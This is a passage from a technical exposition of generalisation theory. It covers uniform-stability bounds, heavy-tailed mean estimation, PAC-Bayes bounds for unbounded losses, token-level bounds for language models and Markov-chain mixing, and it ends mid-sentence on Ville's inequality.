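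Sefidgaran and colleagues also conclude that memorisation is unnecessary for good generalisation, since the compressed model has nearly the same generalisation gap as the original and no adversary can reliably trace its training data. Liu and colleagues have since strengthened the underlying theorem, showing that if CMI grows more slowly than n, an adversary who flags a given share of the training records must flag nearly the same share of fresh records almost as often. But a model with a small gap can still have a large risk, and Attias and colleagues proved their result for learners with nearly optimal risk. Sefidgaran and colleagues acknowledge that the compressed model does not meet the conditions of that result, so accurate learners may still have to memorise.

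## What follows if one training example can change the predictor only slightly?

In the convex problem of Haghifam and colleagues, the predictor generalises even though its parameters reveal the training records, because each record changed the parameters only slightly. Stability bounds use this fact directly. If a learner would have returned nearly the same predictor without a given record, the predictor's loss on that record is close to its loss on a new one.

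Write h_S for the predictor that a learner returns for the sample S. The learner is uniformly stable with parameter gamma if replacing one record in S changes the loss of h_S by at most gamma, for every sample, replacement and test point, however improbable. A learner that ignores its data has gamma = 0. The learner that picks the better of "everyone is ill" and "everyone is healthy" has gamma = 1, because replacing one record can change its choice and so reverse every answer. Its average gap is still tiny, so uniform stability is a poor tool for analysing it. A right-or-wrong loss can only change by 0 or 1, so gamma is 0 or 1 for every deterministic classifier. The theory suits graded losses, or classifiers that randomise their answers, with the loss averaged over the random choices.

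### The average gap

Let Z_i be the i-th record, Z' a fresh record, and S^i the sample with Z' in place of Z_i. The average population risk is the average loss of h_S on Z'. Since Z_i and Z' have the same distribution and are independent of everything else, exchanging them changes no average. The average population risk is therefore also the average loss of the predictor trained on S^i, measured on Z_i. The average empirical risk is the average loss of h_S on Z_i, averaged over i as well. The two predictors come from samples that differ in one record, so their losses on Z_i differ by at most gamma, and

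|E[R(h_S) − R_emp(h_S)]| ≤ gamma.

Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, trace this approach to a 1974 book by Vapnik and Chervonenkis.

### Which learners are stable?

Consider a loss that is convex in a parameter vector w of length at most 1 and changes by at most r when w moves a distance r. A regularised learner minimises R_emp(w) + (lambda/2)|w|², where lambda now sets the strength of a penalty on long vectors. Because of the penalty, moving a distance r from the minimiser raises this objective by at least lambda·r²/2.

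Let w and w' be the minimisers for two samples that differ in one record, and let r be the distance between them. Going from w to w' raises the first objective by at least lambda·r²/2, and going from w' to w raises the second by at least lambda·r²/2. When we add the two increases, the terms the objectives share cancel, leaving only the losses on the two differing records, which contribute at most 2r/n. So lambda·r² ≤ 2r/n, and both r and gamma are at most 2/(lambda·n).

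For a fixed lambda, gamma is of order 1/n. But the penalty pulls w away from the best parameters, which can raise the population risk by up to lambda/2. The average population risk exceeds the best possible by at most lambda/2 + 2/(lambda·n), and this sum is smallest at lambda = 2/sqrt(n), where both terms equal 1/sqrt(n). The lambda that minimises this bound therefore gives a gamma of about 1/sqrt(n), which is much larger than 1/n.

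This argument does not involve the number of parameters. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, point out that for several standard convex problems with d parameters, the best uniform convergence bound is worse by a factor of order sqrt(d).

Hardt, Recht and Singer showed in 2016 that gradient descent is also stable if the loss is convex and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually. If the steps are short enough, two parameter vectors never move further apart when both take a gradient step on the same loss. Only the differing record can move them further apart, and it adds at most 2·eta/n to the distance in a step of size eta. After T steps, gamma is at most 2·eta·T/n.

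Stochastic gradient descent uses one randomly chosen record per step, so it picks the record that differs between the two training sets in about one step out of n. The same limit therefore holds for the loss averaged over the random choices. Longer training weakens the guarantee, but stopping early leaves the empirical risk higher. With n steps of size 1/sqrt(n), gamma is at most 2/sqrt(n), so balancing the two effects again gives a bound of order 1/sqrt(n).

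### The bound of 2002

Markov's inequality can't turn this average into a guarantee for a single sample, because the gap can be negative, and large values of both signs may cancel. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff supplied a high-probability bound in 2002, using McDiarmid's inequality. Replacing one record changes R(h_S) by at most gamma. It changes R_emp(h_S) by at most gamma + 1/n, because the loss on every other record changes by at most gamma and one term of the average is new. The gap therefore changes by at most 2·gamma + 1/n, and with probability at least 1 − delta

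R(h_S) ≤ R_emp(h_S) + gamma + (2·gamma + 1/n)·sqrt(n·ln(1/delta)/2).

Their published constants are slightly larger. If gamma = 1/n, the margin is about three times Hoeffding's margin for a predictor fixed in advance, or 0.037 for n = 10,000 and delta = 0.05. But because the formula multiplies gamma by sqrt(n), the margin for gamma = 1/sqrt(n) is at least 2.4 for every n, which is vacuous for a loss in [0,1]. The learners with the best average guarantees thus had no useful high-probability guarantee.

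The loss of sqrt(n) comes from McDiarmid's inequality, which must hold for functions such as 2·gamma times the number of heads in n coin flips. That function has standard deviation gamma·sqrt(n) because the flips are independent. The generalisation gap has more structure than this function.

### Sixteen years later

Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, replaced the margin with 8·sqrt((2·gamma + 1/n)·ln(8/delta)). Their proof resembles the monitor argument for mutual information, but the monitor selects a run at random, with weights that grow exponentially with the gap. This makes the selection stable, so the argument for the average gap applies to the selected run. For gamma = 1/sqrt(n), the margin shrinks slowly, like n^(−1/4), but the bound is no longer vacuous for large n.

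They also proved that the average squared gap is at most 16·gamma² + 2/n. The typical gap is therefore of order gamma + 1/sqrt(n), without any extra factor, which suggested that the high-probability bound could be improved as well. Their 2019 paper came close, with a margin of order

gamma·ln(n)·ln(n/delta) + sqrt(ln(1/delta)/n).

Apart from logarithmic factors, a learner with gamma = 1/sqrt(n) now had the same guarantee as one that ignores its data. The proof recursively bounds the gap on the full sample by gaps on smaller samples, and the roughly log n levels of recursion produce a factor of ln n.

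### A sum of weakly interacting terms

Bousquet and colleagues found a shorter proof by turning the question into one about moments. For each i, retrain the learner with a fresh record in place of Z_i. Let g_i be the new predictor's population risk minus its loss on Z_i, averaged over the fresh record. Stability implies that n times the generalisation gap differs from the sum of the g_i by at most 2·gamma·n. The terms have two useful properties:

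- The retrained predictor does not depend on Z_i, so g_i averages zero over Z_i when we hold the other records fixed.
- Replacing any other record changes g_i by at most 2·gamma.

The g_i would be independent if gamma were zero, and for positive gamma they interact only weakly. By the first property, the average of g_i·g_j equals the average of the product of two differences: the change in g_i when we replace record j and the change in g_j when we replace record i. Each difference is at most 2·gamma, so this average is at most 4·gamma². The squared gap contains about n² such pairs, each weighted by 1/n², so the interactions add at most about 4·gamma² to its average, in line with the 2018 second-moment bound. The 2002 argument does not use the fact that these correlations are small, so it would give the same bound even if the interacting parts of all n terms were copies of a single variable.

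For higher moments, Bousquet and colleagues group the records into pairs, then fours, then eights, and so on up to the whole sample. At each level they average over the records in the same group and bound the change from one level to the next. Every level contributes a term of order p·n·gamma to the L_p norm, and there are log2(n) levels, which is 27 for a hundred million records. The result is a margin of order

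gamma·ln(n)·ln(1/delta) + sqrt(ln(1/delta)/n).

Bousquet and colleagues also showed why the first term contains ln(1/delta) rather than its square root. Let each record be a fair random sign, and let g_i be gamma times the i-th sign times the sum of all the others. Both properties hold, and the g_i add up to gamma·(T² − n), where T is the sum of all n signs. Since T/sqrt(n) is nearly normal, this sum behaves like n·gamma times the square of a normal variable, whose L_p norm grows in proportion to p. Only the factor ln n remained in doubt, and they asked whether it could be removed.

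### Removing the logarithm

The answer came in August 2026. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that for losses in [0,L] and every p ≥ 2,

‖R(h_S) − R_emp(h_S)‖_p ≤ 33·p·gamma + L·sqrt(2p/n).

By Markov's inequality applied to the p-th moment, the gap is at most e times the right-hand side at p = ln(1/delta), with probability at least 1 − delta.

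The proof splits each g_i into its conditional average given record i and a remainder u_i. The averages are independent and bounded, so they produce the ordinary sampling term. The remainder is doubly centred, meaning it averages to zero over the other records with record i fixed, and over record i with the others fixed. It therefore contains only the interaction between record i and the other records.

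Suppose first that each record is a fair random sign s_i. Double centring makes u_i equal to s_i·q_i, where q_i depends only on the other signs and averages zero. Let U be the sum of the u_i, and let t be a small constant divided by n·gamma. If the average of exp(t|U|) stays below some constant for every n, then ‖U‖_p is at most a constant times p·n·gamma, because |U|^p ≤ (p/(e·t))^p·exp(t|U|).

The terms u_i are dependent, so this exponential moment doesn't factor into a product as it does for independent losses. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen use an elementary inequality to reduce the problem to two averages. One involves the sum of the u_i², which McDiarmid's inequality controls. The other is the average of the product of the factors 1 + s_i·a_i, where a_i is a small multiple of q_i.

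The average of this product equals the expected number of strings that a certain random rule leaves unchanged. The rule maps strings of n signs to strings of n signs. For each position i, it makes one random draw, which it uses for every input string, and outputs +1 there with probability (1 + a_i)/2, where a_i depends on the other positions of the input. If every a_i were zero, the rule would send all strings to the same random string, so exactly one string would stay fixed. When the a_i are small and change little from string to string, a second fixed string is unlikely, so the expected number stays below a constant, whatever the length of the strings. The argument treats all n records at once instead of passing through log2(n) levels, so no logarithm appears.

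The result for signs extends to records of any other kind through the pairs and coin flips of the second-sample argument. Once the pairs are fixed, only the coin flips are random, so the result applies. The remainders may then no longer average exactly zero, but applying McDiarmid's inequality twice shows that the correction is no larger than the main term.

### Could a better proof remove ln(1/delta) as well?

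*A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) had constructed stable learners whose gap is of order gamma + 1/sqrt(n) with constant probability. It was unclear whether a learner with bounded losses can also have the long tail. In the example with random signs, g_i can be as large as gamma·n, which is 10,000 for gamma = 10^−4 and n = 10^8, and losses in [0,1] cannot produce terms that large. A learner could imitate the example by making predictions of size gamma·T, but those predictions fall outside the permitted range just when the term gamma·ln(1/delta) begins to exceed the sampling term, and clipping them removes the long tail.

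Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, solved this problem, also in August, with a learner that looks at an enormous number of meaningless features. Each feature is a fair coin flip for every patient. Among exponentially many of them, one will occasionally be positive for at least five eighths of the training records. The learner gives weight to a feature only when its count comes close to that threshold, and it raises the weight gradually, so no single record changes any loss by more than gamma. When a feature does cross the threshold, the predictor's loss falls on the training records but not on new ones. For a single such learner, and for every p from 1 up to a constant fraction of n, the gap reaches a constant times

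min(1, gamma·p + sqrt(p/n))

with probability at least exp(−p).

No bound that depends only on gamma and the range of the loss can therefore improve on the order of the new bound. A sharper guarantee has to use other properties, such as the curvature of the loss or the randomness of the algorithm. The construction is artificial, and ordinary learners may well have lighter tails.

### Vectors, random seeds and faster rates

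*Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, November 2026) extends the theorem from numbers to vectors of any dimension, with a different proof. The vector version also covers the difference between the gradients of the population and empirical risks. This matters for non-convex training, where an algorithm may stop at a point where the empirical gradient is small but which is nowhere near a minimum.

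The extension also replaces the single gamma with a separate limit for each position in the sample, and the bound depends on the root mean square of these limits. Suppose an algorithm goes through 10,000 records in a fixed order, and one position has a limit of 0.01 while all the others have 10^−4. The largest limit is a hundred times the usual one, but the root mean square is only 1.4·10^−4. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD*, had used position-by-position limits to analyse training on many machines that exchange parameters with their neighbours. Their bound contained the logarithm of the total number of records, which the new theorem removes. For algorithms that use a random seed, the theorem needs stability only on average over seeds, and bounds the root mean square gap over seeds.

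Some learners also have a faster rate. If the loss itself is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as (lambda/2)|w|², the learner needs no added penalty, and a predictor with nearly optimal risk must lie close to the best one, as in the localised bounds for least squares. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked in 2009 whether the empirical risk minimiser's risk is then within order ln(1/delta)/(lambda·n) of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − delta. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy proved this in 2021 with an extra factor ln n, and the November paper removes that factor.

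### Rates and constants

The table compares the margins from these results for two regularised learners with gamma = 10^−4 and losses in [0,1]. The first has n = 10^8 and lambda = 2/sqrt(n), the value that gives the most accurate regularised learner. The second has n = 10,000 and needs lambda = 2 to be equally stable. A parameter vector of length 1 then incurs a penalty of 1, as large as the whole range of the loss, so the data have little effect on this learner. The table omits the 2019 bound of Feldman and Vondrák because it contains an unspecified constant.

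| Bound | n = 10,000, delta = 0.05 | n = 10^8, delta = 0.05 | n = 10^8, delta = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDiarmid, the argument of 2002 | 0.037 | vacuous (2.4) | vacuous |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Bousquet and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.75 | vacuous |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, August 2026 | 0.093 | 0.028 | 0.13 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, November 2026 | 0.066 | 0.042 | 0.13 |
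| Second moment of 2018, with Chebyshev | 0.063 | 0.0019 | 0.42 |
| Hoeffding, for a predictor fixed in advance | 0.012 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

For a hundred million records, the August bound gives a margin of about 0.03, where the guarantee was previously vacuous. For 10,000 records its margin is 0.09, against 0.04 for the 2002 bound, because of the factor 33 and the factor e from the conversion to a tail bound. With this gamma, the August bound is better only above about 46,000 records. Constants also explain why the bound of Bousquet and colleagues gives larger margins than the 2018 bound in both columns at 95% confidence, despite its much better rate.

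The second-moment row is surprising because, at 95% confidence and n = 10^8, Chebyshev's inequality and a 2018 result give a margin about fifteen times smaller than the best exponential bound does. The November paper's second-moment bound lowers the margin for 10,000 records from 0.063 to 0.023, smaller than every other entry in that column except the fixed predictor's. Exponential bounds are worth using only at high confidence. For n = 10^8, the August bound gives a smaller margin than Chebyshev's inequality only when delta is below roughly one in 50,000.

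The order of the stability term is now settled, but its constant is uncertain by a factor of about 23,000. The November paper's matching lower bound has the constant 1/256, while the August upper bound multiplies gamma·ln(1/delta) by about 90.

### Why gamma is seldom known for deep networks

All these bounds need a value of gamma, but nobody can usually supply a useful one for a deep network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, says that uniform stability can be too strong a condition for large non-convex models because it has to hold for every sample and every test point.

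Many networks violate this stability condition completely. Suppose a network always fits its training set without error, and we train it once on a sample in which a certain patient is labelled "ill" and once on the same sample with that patient relabelled "healthy". The two trained networks give different answers for that patient, so the loss against the label "ill" goes from 0 to 1. Gamma is therefore 1, even if the two networks agree about everyone else.

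Bousquet and colleagues suggest excluding test points that belong to the training set and replacing the empirical risk with the leave-one-out error, which scores each training example with a predictor trained on the others. Devroye and Wagner used a similar approach in 1979 for the rule that copies the label of the nearest training example, which has a meaningful guarantee even though it also makes no training errors. But no one had proved useful stability for realistic learners that fit their data perfectly, and computing the leave-one-out error directly takes one training run per example.

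The proof for gradient descent does not carry over to networks either. Without convexity, a gradient step can multiply the distance between two parameter vectors by up to 1 + eta·beta, where eta is the step size and beta limits how fast the gradient changes. If eta·beta is 0.01, the distance can grow by a factor of about 10^43 over 10,000 steps. Real training runs probably separate far less, but a proof would have to show this for every possible sample.

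Experiments can't establish a uniform bound, because they only give lower limits on the largest possible change. Even if replacing one record and retraining the network changes no measured loss by more than 0.001, some other sample, replacement or test point may still produce a change of 0.5. Weaker definitions of stability, which average over samples drawn from the data distribution, are closer to what such experiments measure, but Feldman and Vondrák note that most of them lead only to bounds on the average or the second moment of the generalisation gap.

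A developer can instead build stability into the algorithm. Differentially private prediction lets one record change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most exp(eps), and Feldman and Vondrák show that gamma is then at most exp(eps) − 1 for the average loss. This bound is 1.72 for eps = 1, which is vacuous, and 0.105 for eps = 0.1. The gamma of 10^−4 used in the table would require an eps of about 10^−4, and a predictor that depends so little on each record needs very many records to learn anything.

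## What if losses are unbounded, examples are dependent or deployment differs from the sample?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that losses lie in [0,1], that the records are independent and that the predictor will be used on data from the same distribution as the sample. But a language model's log loss has no upper limit, the words of a document depend on one another, and hospitals use predictors on patients unlike those in the sample. Theorists can relax each assumption, but applying the relaxed theorem usually requires a number that the user does not have, such as a variance, a mixing time or a divergence.

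### Estimating a mean when the tails are heavy

Suppose a fixed predictor's losses have standard deviation sigma = 1 and no upper limit, and we have n = 10,000 examples. If we know nothing else, Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of sigma/sqrt(n·delta). The margin is 0.045 at delta = 0.05, but 10 at a delta of one in a million. If the losses were normal, the margin at one in a million would be 0.049.

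*Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (Catoni, 2010) constructs a distribution for which the sample mean nearly attains Chebyshev's bound. For a margin of 10, take a quantity that is zero except once in ten billion draws, when it is equally likely to be 100,000 or −100,000. Its variance is 1. A single nonzero value among 10,000 draws moves the average by 10, and the chance of drawing one is almost exactly one in a million.

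A different estimate of the mean avoids the problem. The median-of-means estimator splits the records into k blocks of equal size, averages each block and returns the median of the k averages. In the example, one extreme value spoils one block and the median stays where it was. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, prove that with k = 8·ln(1/delta) blocks, rounded up, the estimate misses the mean by more than

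sigma · sqrt(32·ln(1/delta)/n)

with probability at most delta. For a delta of one in a million this means 111 blocks of 90 records and a margin of 0.21.

The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality only to show that the average of each block of m records lies within 2·sigma/sqrt(m) of the mean with probability at least 3/4. The median of these averages can lie further away only if at least half the blocks miss that range, and we expect at most a quarter to miss it. Each block either misses or doesn't, and the blocks are independent, so by Hoeffding's inequality the share that miss exceeds its mean by 1/4 with probability at most exp(−k/8), where k is the number of blocks. The constant 32 is not the best possible, and 33 larger blocks would give a margin of about 0.17.

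Catoni's estimator keeps all the records together but reduces the influence of extreme ones. The sample mean is the number y for which the differences L_i − y add up to zero. Catoni instead solves

psi(a(L_1 − y)) + ... + psi(a(L_n − y)) = 0,

where a is a small positive scale and psi(x) is ln(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x, with the mirror image for negative x. Near zero psi(x) is almost x, but it grows only logarithmically. In the example, with the best a for a delta of one in a million, a value of 100,000 counts as about 307, so it moves the estimate by 0.03 instead of 10.

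The function psi also makes Chernoff's method work. Since exp(psi(x)) is at most 1 + x + x²/2, the average of exp(psi(x)) is finite whenever the variance is. Multiplying over the records and applying Markov's inequality gives a margin of sqrt(2·sigma²·ln(2/delta)/n), apart from a tiny correction. When delta is one in a million, the margin is 0.054, within about 10% of the margin for normal losses. Lugosi and Mendelson note that the factor sqrt(2) is the best possible. The advantage also extends to distributions that aren't contrived. Catoni obtained confidence intervals more than 25% narrower for simple mixtures of normal curves with 100 to 2,000 records.

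Both estimators need delta in advance, because it determines the number of blocks or the scale a. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that this is unavoidable, since no single estimator achieves such margins at widely different confidence levels for every distribution with finite variance. The margins also contain sigma, which we cannot reliably estimate from a sample when the tails are this heavy. In the example, 999,999 samples in a million contain only zeros and so have a sample variance of zero. Catoni states that no observable confidence interval is possible when all we know is that the variance is finite. A user therefore needs outside information that bounds the variance or the kurtosis, which is the fourth central moment divided by the square of the variance.

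Median-of-means may not help at ordinary confidence levels. At delta = 0.05 its margin is 0.098, twice Chebyshev's, and it becomes smaller than Chebyshev's only when delta is below about 1 in 160. But a learner who chooses among many predictors needs very high confidence in each one. In Catoni's example, the learner chooses 10 parameters out of 100, which gives 1.7·10^13 possible choices. A union bound over all of them gives a margin of 0.083 with Catoni's estimator and 186,000 with Chebyshev's inequality.

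### Losses that cannot be negative

A guarantee on the population risk fails only when the sample mean is too low. If the loss is never negative, one enormous value can push the sample mean far too high, but no single value can pull it far too low. The plain sample mean is therefore much less prone to large underestimates than to large overestimates.

To see this, let s be the average of L². For x ≥ 0, exp(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2, so for every lambda > 0

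E[exp(−lambda L)] ≤ 1 − lambda·R(h) + lambda² s/2 ≤ exp(−lambda·R(h) + lambda² s/2).

Chernoff's method then gives, with probability at least 1 − delta,

R(h) ≤ R_emp(h) + sqrt(2s·ln(1/delta)/n).

| Method, n = 10,000 | What we must know | delta = 0.05 | delta = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean, Chebyshev | Variance 1 | 0.045 | 10 |
| Median-of-means | Variance 1 | 0.098 | 0.21 |
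| Catoni's estimator | Variance 1 | 0.027 | 0.054 |
| Sample mean, upper limit on the risk only | Loss never negative, s at most 1 | 0.024 | 0.053 |
| Sample mean, normal losses | Normal with variance 1 | 0.020 | 0.049 |

*A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (Eshima, Esposito and Paudice, 2026) credits Aminian with extending this result to losses of infinite variance earlier in 2026. The extension holds if the average of L^p is finite for some p between 1 and 2. The margin then shrinks like n^(−(p−1)/p), which is n^(−1/3) for p = 1.5. If the average of L^1.5 is 1, the margin at a failure probability of one in a million is 0.16. Median-of-means has the same rate when the variance is infinite, and Lugosi and Mendelson show that no estimator of a mean improves on this rate in both directions.

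McDiarmid's inequality requires that no single record can change a function f by more than a fixed amount, and unbounded losses violate this. Eshima and colleagues replace the condition with a one-sided one. Let D_i be the amount by which f could still rise if we replaced record i alone. If V bounds the sum over i of the average of D_i^p, whatever the other records are, then

P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−((p − 1)/p) · t^(p/(p−1))/V^(1/(p−1))).

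For p = 2, this bound is exp(−t²/(2V)). Setting f to minus the empirical risk recovers Aminian's bound with the same constants. The theorem also applies to G, the largest value of R(h) − R_emp(h) over a class of predictors. Replacing record i can raise G by at most 1/n times the largest loss of any predictor in the class on that record. If those largest losses have a finite p-th moment, a Rademacher bound holds for the whole class even when the losses have infinite variance. Without the one-sided condition, exponential tails are impossible in general, and a finite p-th moment alone gives only a tail that falls like a power of t.

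Birrell (2026), in *A Generalized McDiarmid Inequality*, bounds both tails but requires the differences to be sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential. The effect of changing one variable may also depend on another. Birrell applies the result to training diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove random noise. Training reuses each image with many noise draws, and changing one draw can alter the loss by an amount that depends on the image and has no fixed limit. As the number of draws per image grows, the bound approaches the one we would get by averaging the noise out completely. When the differences are bounded by c, Birrell's method has an exponent of lambda²c²/2 where Hoeffding's lemma has lambda²c²/8, so the margin is twice McDiarmid's.

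### Smoothing, clipping and moment conditions

For a language model there is a simpler remedy, because we can change the model slightly. The log loss of a prediction is −log2 of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, where a token is a word or part of a word. It has no upper limit because the probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. Smoothing mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the V tokens in the vocabulary, which gets a weight of alpha. The loss then lies in an interval of length

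log2(1 + (1 − alpha)·V/alpha).

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and alpha = 0.01, the loss interval is 21.6 bits wide, and smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.015 bits. Reducing alpha to 0.0001 widens the interval to only 28.3 bits.

Clipping records every loss above a limit c as c and leaves the model unchanged. The guarantee then applies to the clipped loss. The true risk can exceed the clipped risk by at most s/(4c), where s is a bound on the second moment of the loss L, because L − c is never more than L²/(4c). Extending the guarantee to the true risk in this way therefore requires a bound on the second moment again.

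When losses are unbounded, the exponential moment used to derive PAC-Bayes bounds can be infinite. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* bounds the loss of each predictor h by its own constant K(h), applies Hoeffding's lemma to each predictor and leaves the average of exp(lambda²K(h)²/(8n)) over the prior in the bound. With a normal prior over the weights of a linear predictor, this average is finite for the cross-entropy loss if lambda is small enough, because K(h) grows in proportion to the size of the weights. For squared error, K(h) grows with the square of their size, so the average is infinite for every lambda.

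If we only have a variance, we can change measure with the chi-squared divergence instead. Alquier and Guedj's bound, which Ohnishi and Honorio list beside their own, follows from applying Markov's inequality to the squared gap. Its margin is of order

sigma · sqrt((1 + chi²(Q,P))/(n·delta)).

Suppose the prior weights 1,000 candidates equally and the posterior spreads its weight evenly over 100 of them, so that chi² is 9. With n = 10,000, delta = 0.05 and sigma = 1, the margin is 0.14. But chi² is at least exp(KL) − 1, so at a KL divergence of 100 nats the margin would be at least 10^20.

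Non-negative losses also avoid this. If the second moment of every predictor's loss is at most s, the exponential bound for such losses replaces Hoeffding's lemma in the first step of the derivation, and the rest is unchanged. With the best lambda, the margin is sqrt(2s(KL(Q,P) + ln(1/delta))/n). For s = 1, it is 0.033 for the 100 candidates and 0.14 at 100 nats, twice the margin for losses in [0,1]. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues credit Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, and Haddouche and Guedj, with PAC-Bayes bounds for losses with a bounded second moment.

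*PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* (2019) replaces the empirical risk with a robust estimate, in the spirit of Catoni's, and requires three finite moments. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues warn that one term in its bounds may grow with the number of records. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) derives bounds for a range of tail behaviours that don't require choosing lambda beforehand. For bounded losses, this adds 1 + ln n nats, or 10.2 for n = 10,000.

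Average guarantees behave similarly. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) bounds the average gap when only a moment of order q between 1 and 2 is finite, using a measure of dependence between predictor and sample in place of mutual information. The rate is n^(−(1−1/q)), the same as for estimating a single mean.

### Tokens as data points

The proof of McDiarmid's inequality already contained a version of Hoeffding's inequality that needs no independence. Let X_1, ..., X_n be random quantities, each with mean zero given the earlier ones and each confined, given the earlier ones, to an interval of length c_i. Azuma's inequality says that

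P(X_1 + ... + X_n ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/(c_1² + ... + c_n²)).

Text fits this condition. A training set can be treated as one sequence of m tokens x_1, ..., x_m. For a fixed language model h, the expected loss at position i is the average over the tokens that could follow the earlier ones. The actual loss minus this expected loss has mean zero given the earlier tokens, however strongly the tokens depend on one another.

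Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, combine this observation with the weighted union bound. With probability at least 1 − delta, every model h in a countable set satisfies

(average over i of E[loss at i, given the tokens before i]) ≤ (average training loss) + Delta · sqrt((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/delta))/(2m)).

Delta is the length of the interval containing the smoothed loss, or the root mean square of the lengths if they vary between positions. P(h) is the model's prior weight, which depends, as before, on the length of its compressed description.

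Earlier bounds for language models treated whole documents as the independent records, so m was the number of documents. For a model that compresses to a billion bits, trained on a trillion tokens in a billion documents, with Delta = 21.6 bits, the margin is 12.7 bits per token if we count documents and 0.4 bits if we count tokens. The bound that counts documents is nearly useless, because guessing uniformly among 32,000 tokens gives a loss of only 15 bits.

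The left-hand side of the bound averages over the contexts in the training set and redraws only the token that follows each one. In medical terms, it is a guarantee for the same patients with their diagnoses drawn again. Lotfi and colleagues say that the guarantee does not cover new contexts. If the preceding tokens fully determine each token in a passage, redrawing returns the same token and the left-hand side equals the training loss. A model that had memorised the passage and learned nothing else would then satisfy the bound.

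The guarantee is informative where the next token is uncertain, as at the start of a sentence, because a model that had memorised the training token would incur a high loss when we redraw it. Lotfi and colleagues estimated this uncertainty with LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, and found that it remained high even hundreds of tokens into a passage. They also estimated the left-hand side for GPT-2 models with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and found a 97.9% correlation with the models' accuracy on other tasks. I would not put much weight on that correlation, because the models differ mainly in size, and nearly every measure of quality improves with size.

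### Sequences that forget

A guarantee for new sequences has to assume something about how quickly dependence fades. The usual model is a Markov chain, in which the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state. Its mixing time tau(eps) is the number of steps needed for the distributions reached from any two starting states to be within eps of each other in total variation.

McDiarmid's inequality holds for Markov chains if we multiply the sum of squares in its exponent by

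tau_min = the smallest value over eps of tau(eps)·((2 − eps)/(1 − eps))².

In the bound, n dependent records count as n/tau_min independent ones. Suppose a hospital's blood analyser is either sound or faulty, switches between the two with probability 1% after each record, and makes the predictor err whenever it is faulty. The distributions of the analyser's state after a sound start and after a faulty start differ by 0.98^t after t records, which gives a tau_min of about 307. A sample of 10,000 records then counts as 33, and the margin at delta = 0.05 grows from 1.2 percentage points to 21. This penalty is partly an artefact of the proof, because the average error rate in this example has the same variance as it would with about 101 independent records.

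Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, apply this inequality to language models. The training data are N independent sequences of T tokens each, and the model predicts each token from the rho tokens before it. Scores for each token lie between −B and B, and the vocabulary has d tokens. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality turns the concentration bound into a limit on the average gap,

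E[gap] ≤ (2B(1 + 2·rho) + ln d) · sqrt(tau_min · I(S;W)/(2NT)),

where I(S;W) is again the mutual information. The population risk here is the average loss on fresh sequences, so this guarantee does extend to new documents, though only on average over training sets.

The factor 1 + 2·rho appears because changing one token affects the loss on that token and on the next rho predictions, whose contexts contain it. A refined version of the theorem drops this factor and uses the mixing time of the whole context window instead of that of the single token. A window of rho tokens keeps some of its original tokens until rho steps have passed, so its tau_min is at least 4·rho, and the bound still grows at least like the square root of the context length.

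With B = 10, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens, the refined bound is at least 1,900 times sqrt(I(S;W)/(2NT)). For the bound to guarantee an average gap of at most one nat per token with a trillion training tokens, the model could contain no more than about 100 kilobytes of information about its training data, even if the tokens were independent. Kavian and colleagues also replace I(S;W) with the information in a compressed version of the model, which keeps the bound finite for deterministic training.

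Their experiments support the direction of the effect. On TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories, longer contexts lowered both training and test loss over a wide range of lengths, but they lowered training loss more, so the gap widened. On ETTh2, a real-world time series, they found no statistically supported benefit from looking back further than about 24 hours.

Nobody knows the mixing time of English, and it may not be detectable from a sample. If the blood analyser switched state only once in 100,000 records on average, a sample of 10,000 would contain no switch 90% of the time. A sample taken entirely while the analyser was working properly would look like independent data on which the predictor makes no errors, although it errs on half of all records in the long run.

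Mixing times can also vary widely between similar systems. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, treat a language model as a Markov chain whose states are all possible contexts. They trained a tiny model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context length of three, then varied its temperature, which controls how random its choices are. The chain settled into its long-run behaviour after about 30 steps at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, it had not settled after a million steps.

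### Stopping when the results look good

The sample size can depend on the data. A tester may compute Hoeffding's limit after every batch of results and stop as soon as it falls below a target. The limit is valid at any sample size fixed in advance, but the tester stops at one where the results happened to look good. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a tester who checks after every record and never stops will eventually see a false limit with probability one, unless the predictor's loss never varies.

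The remedy uses a supermartingale, a sequence of random quantities in which the average of the next value, given the past, is never more than the present value. Ville's inequality says that if such a sequence M_0, M_1, ... is never negative and starts at 1, then

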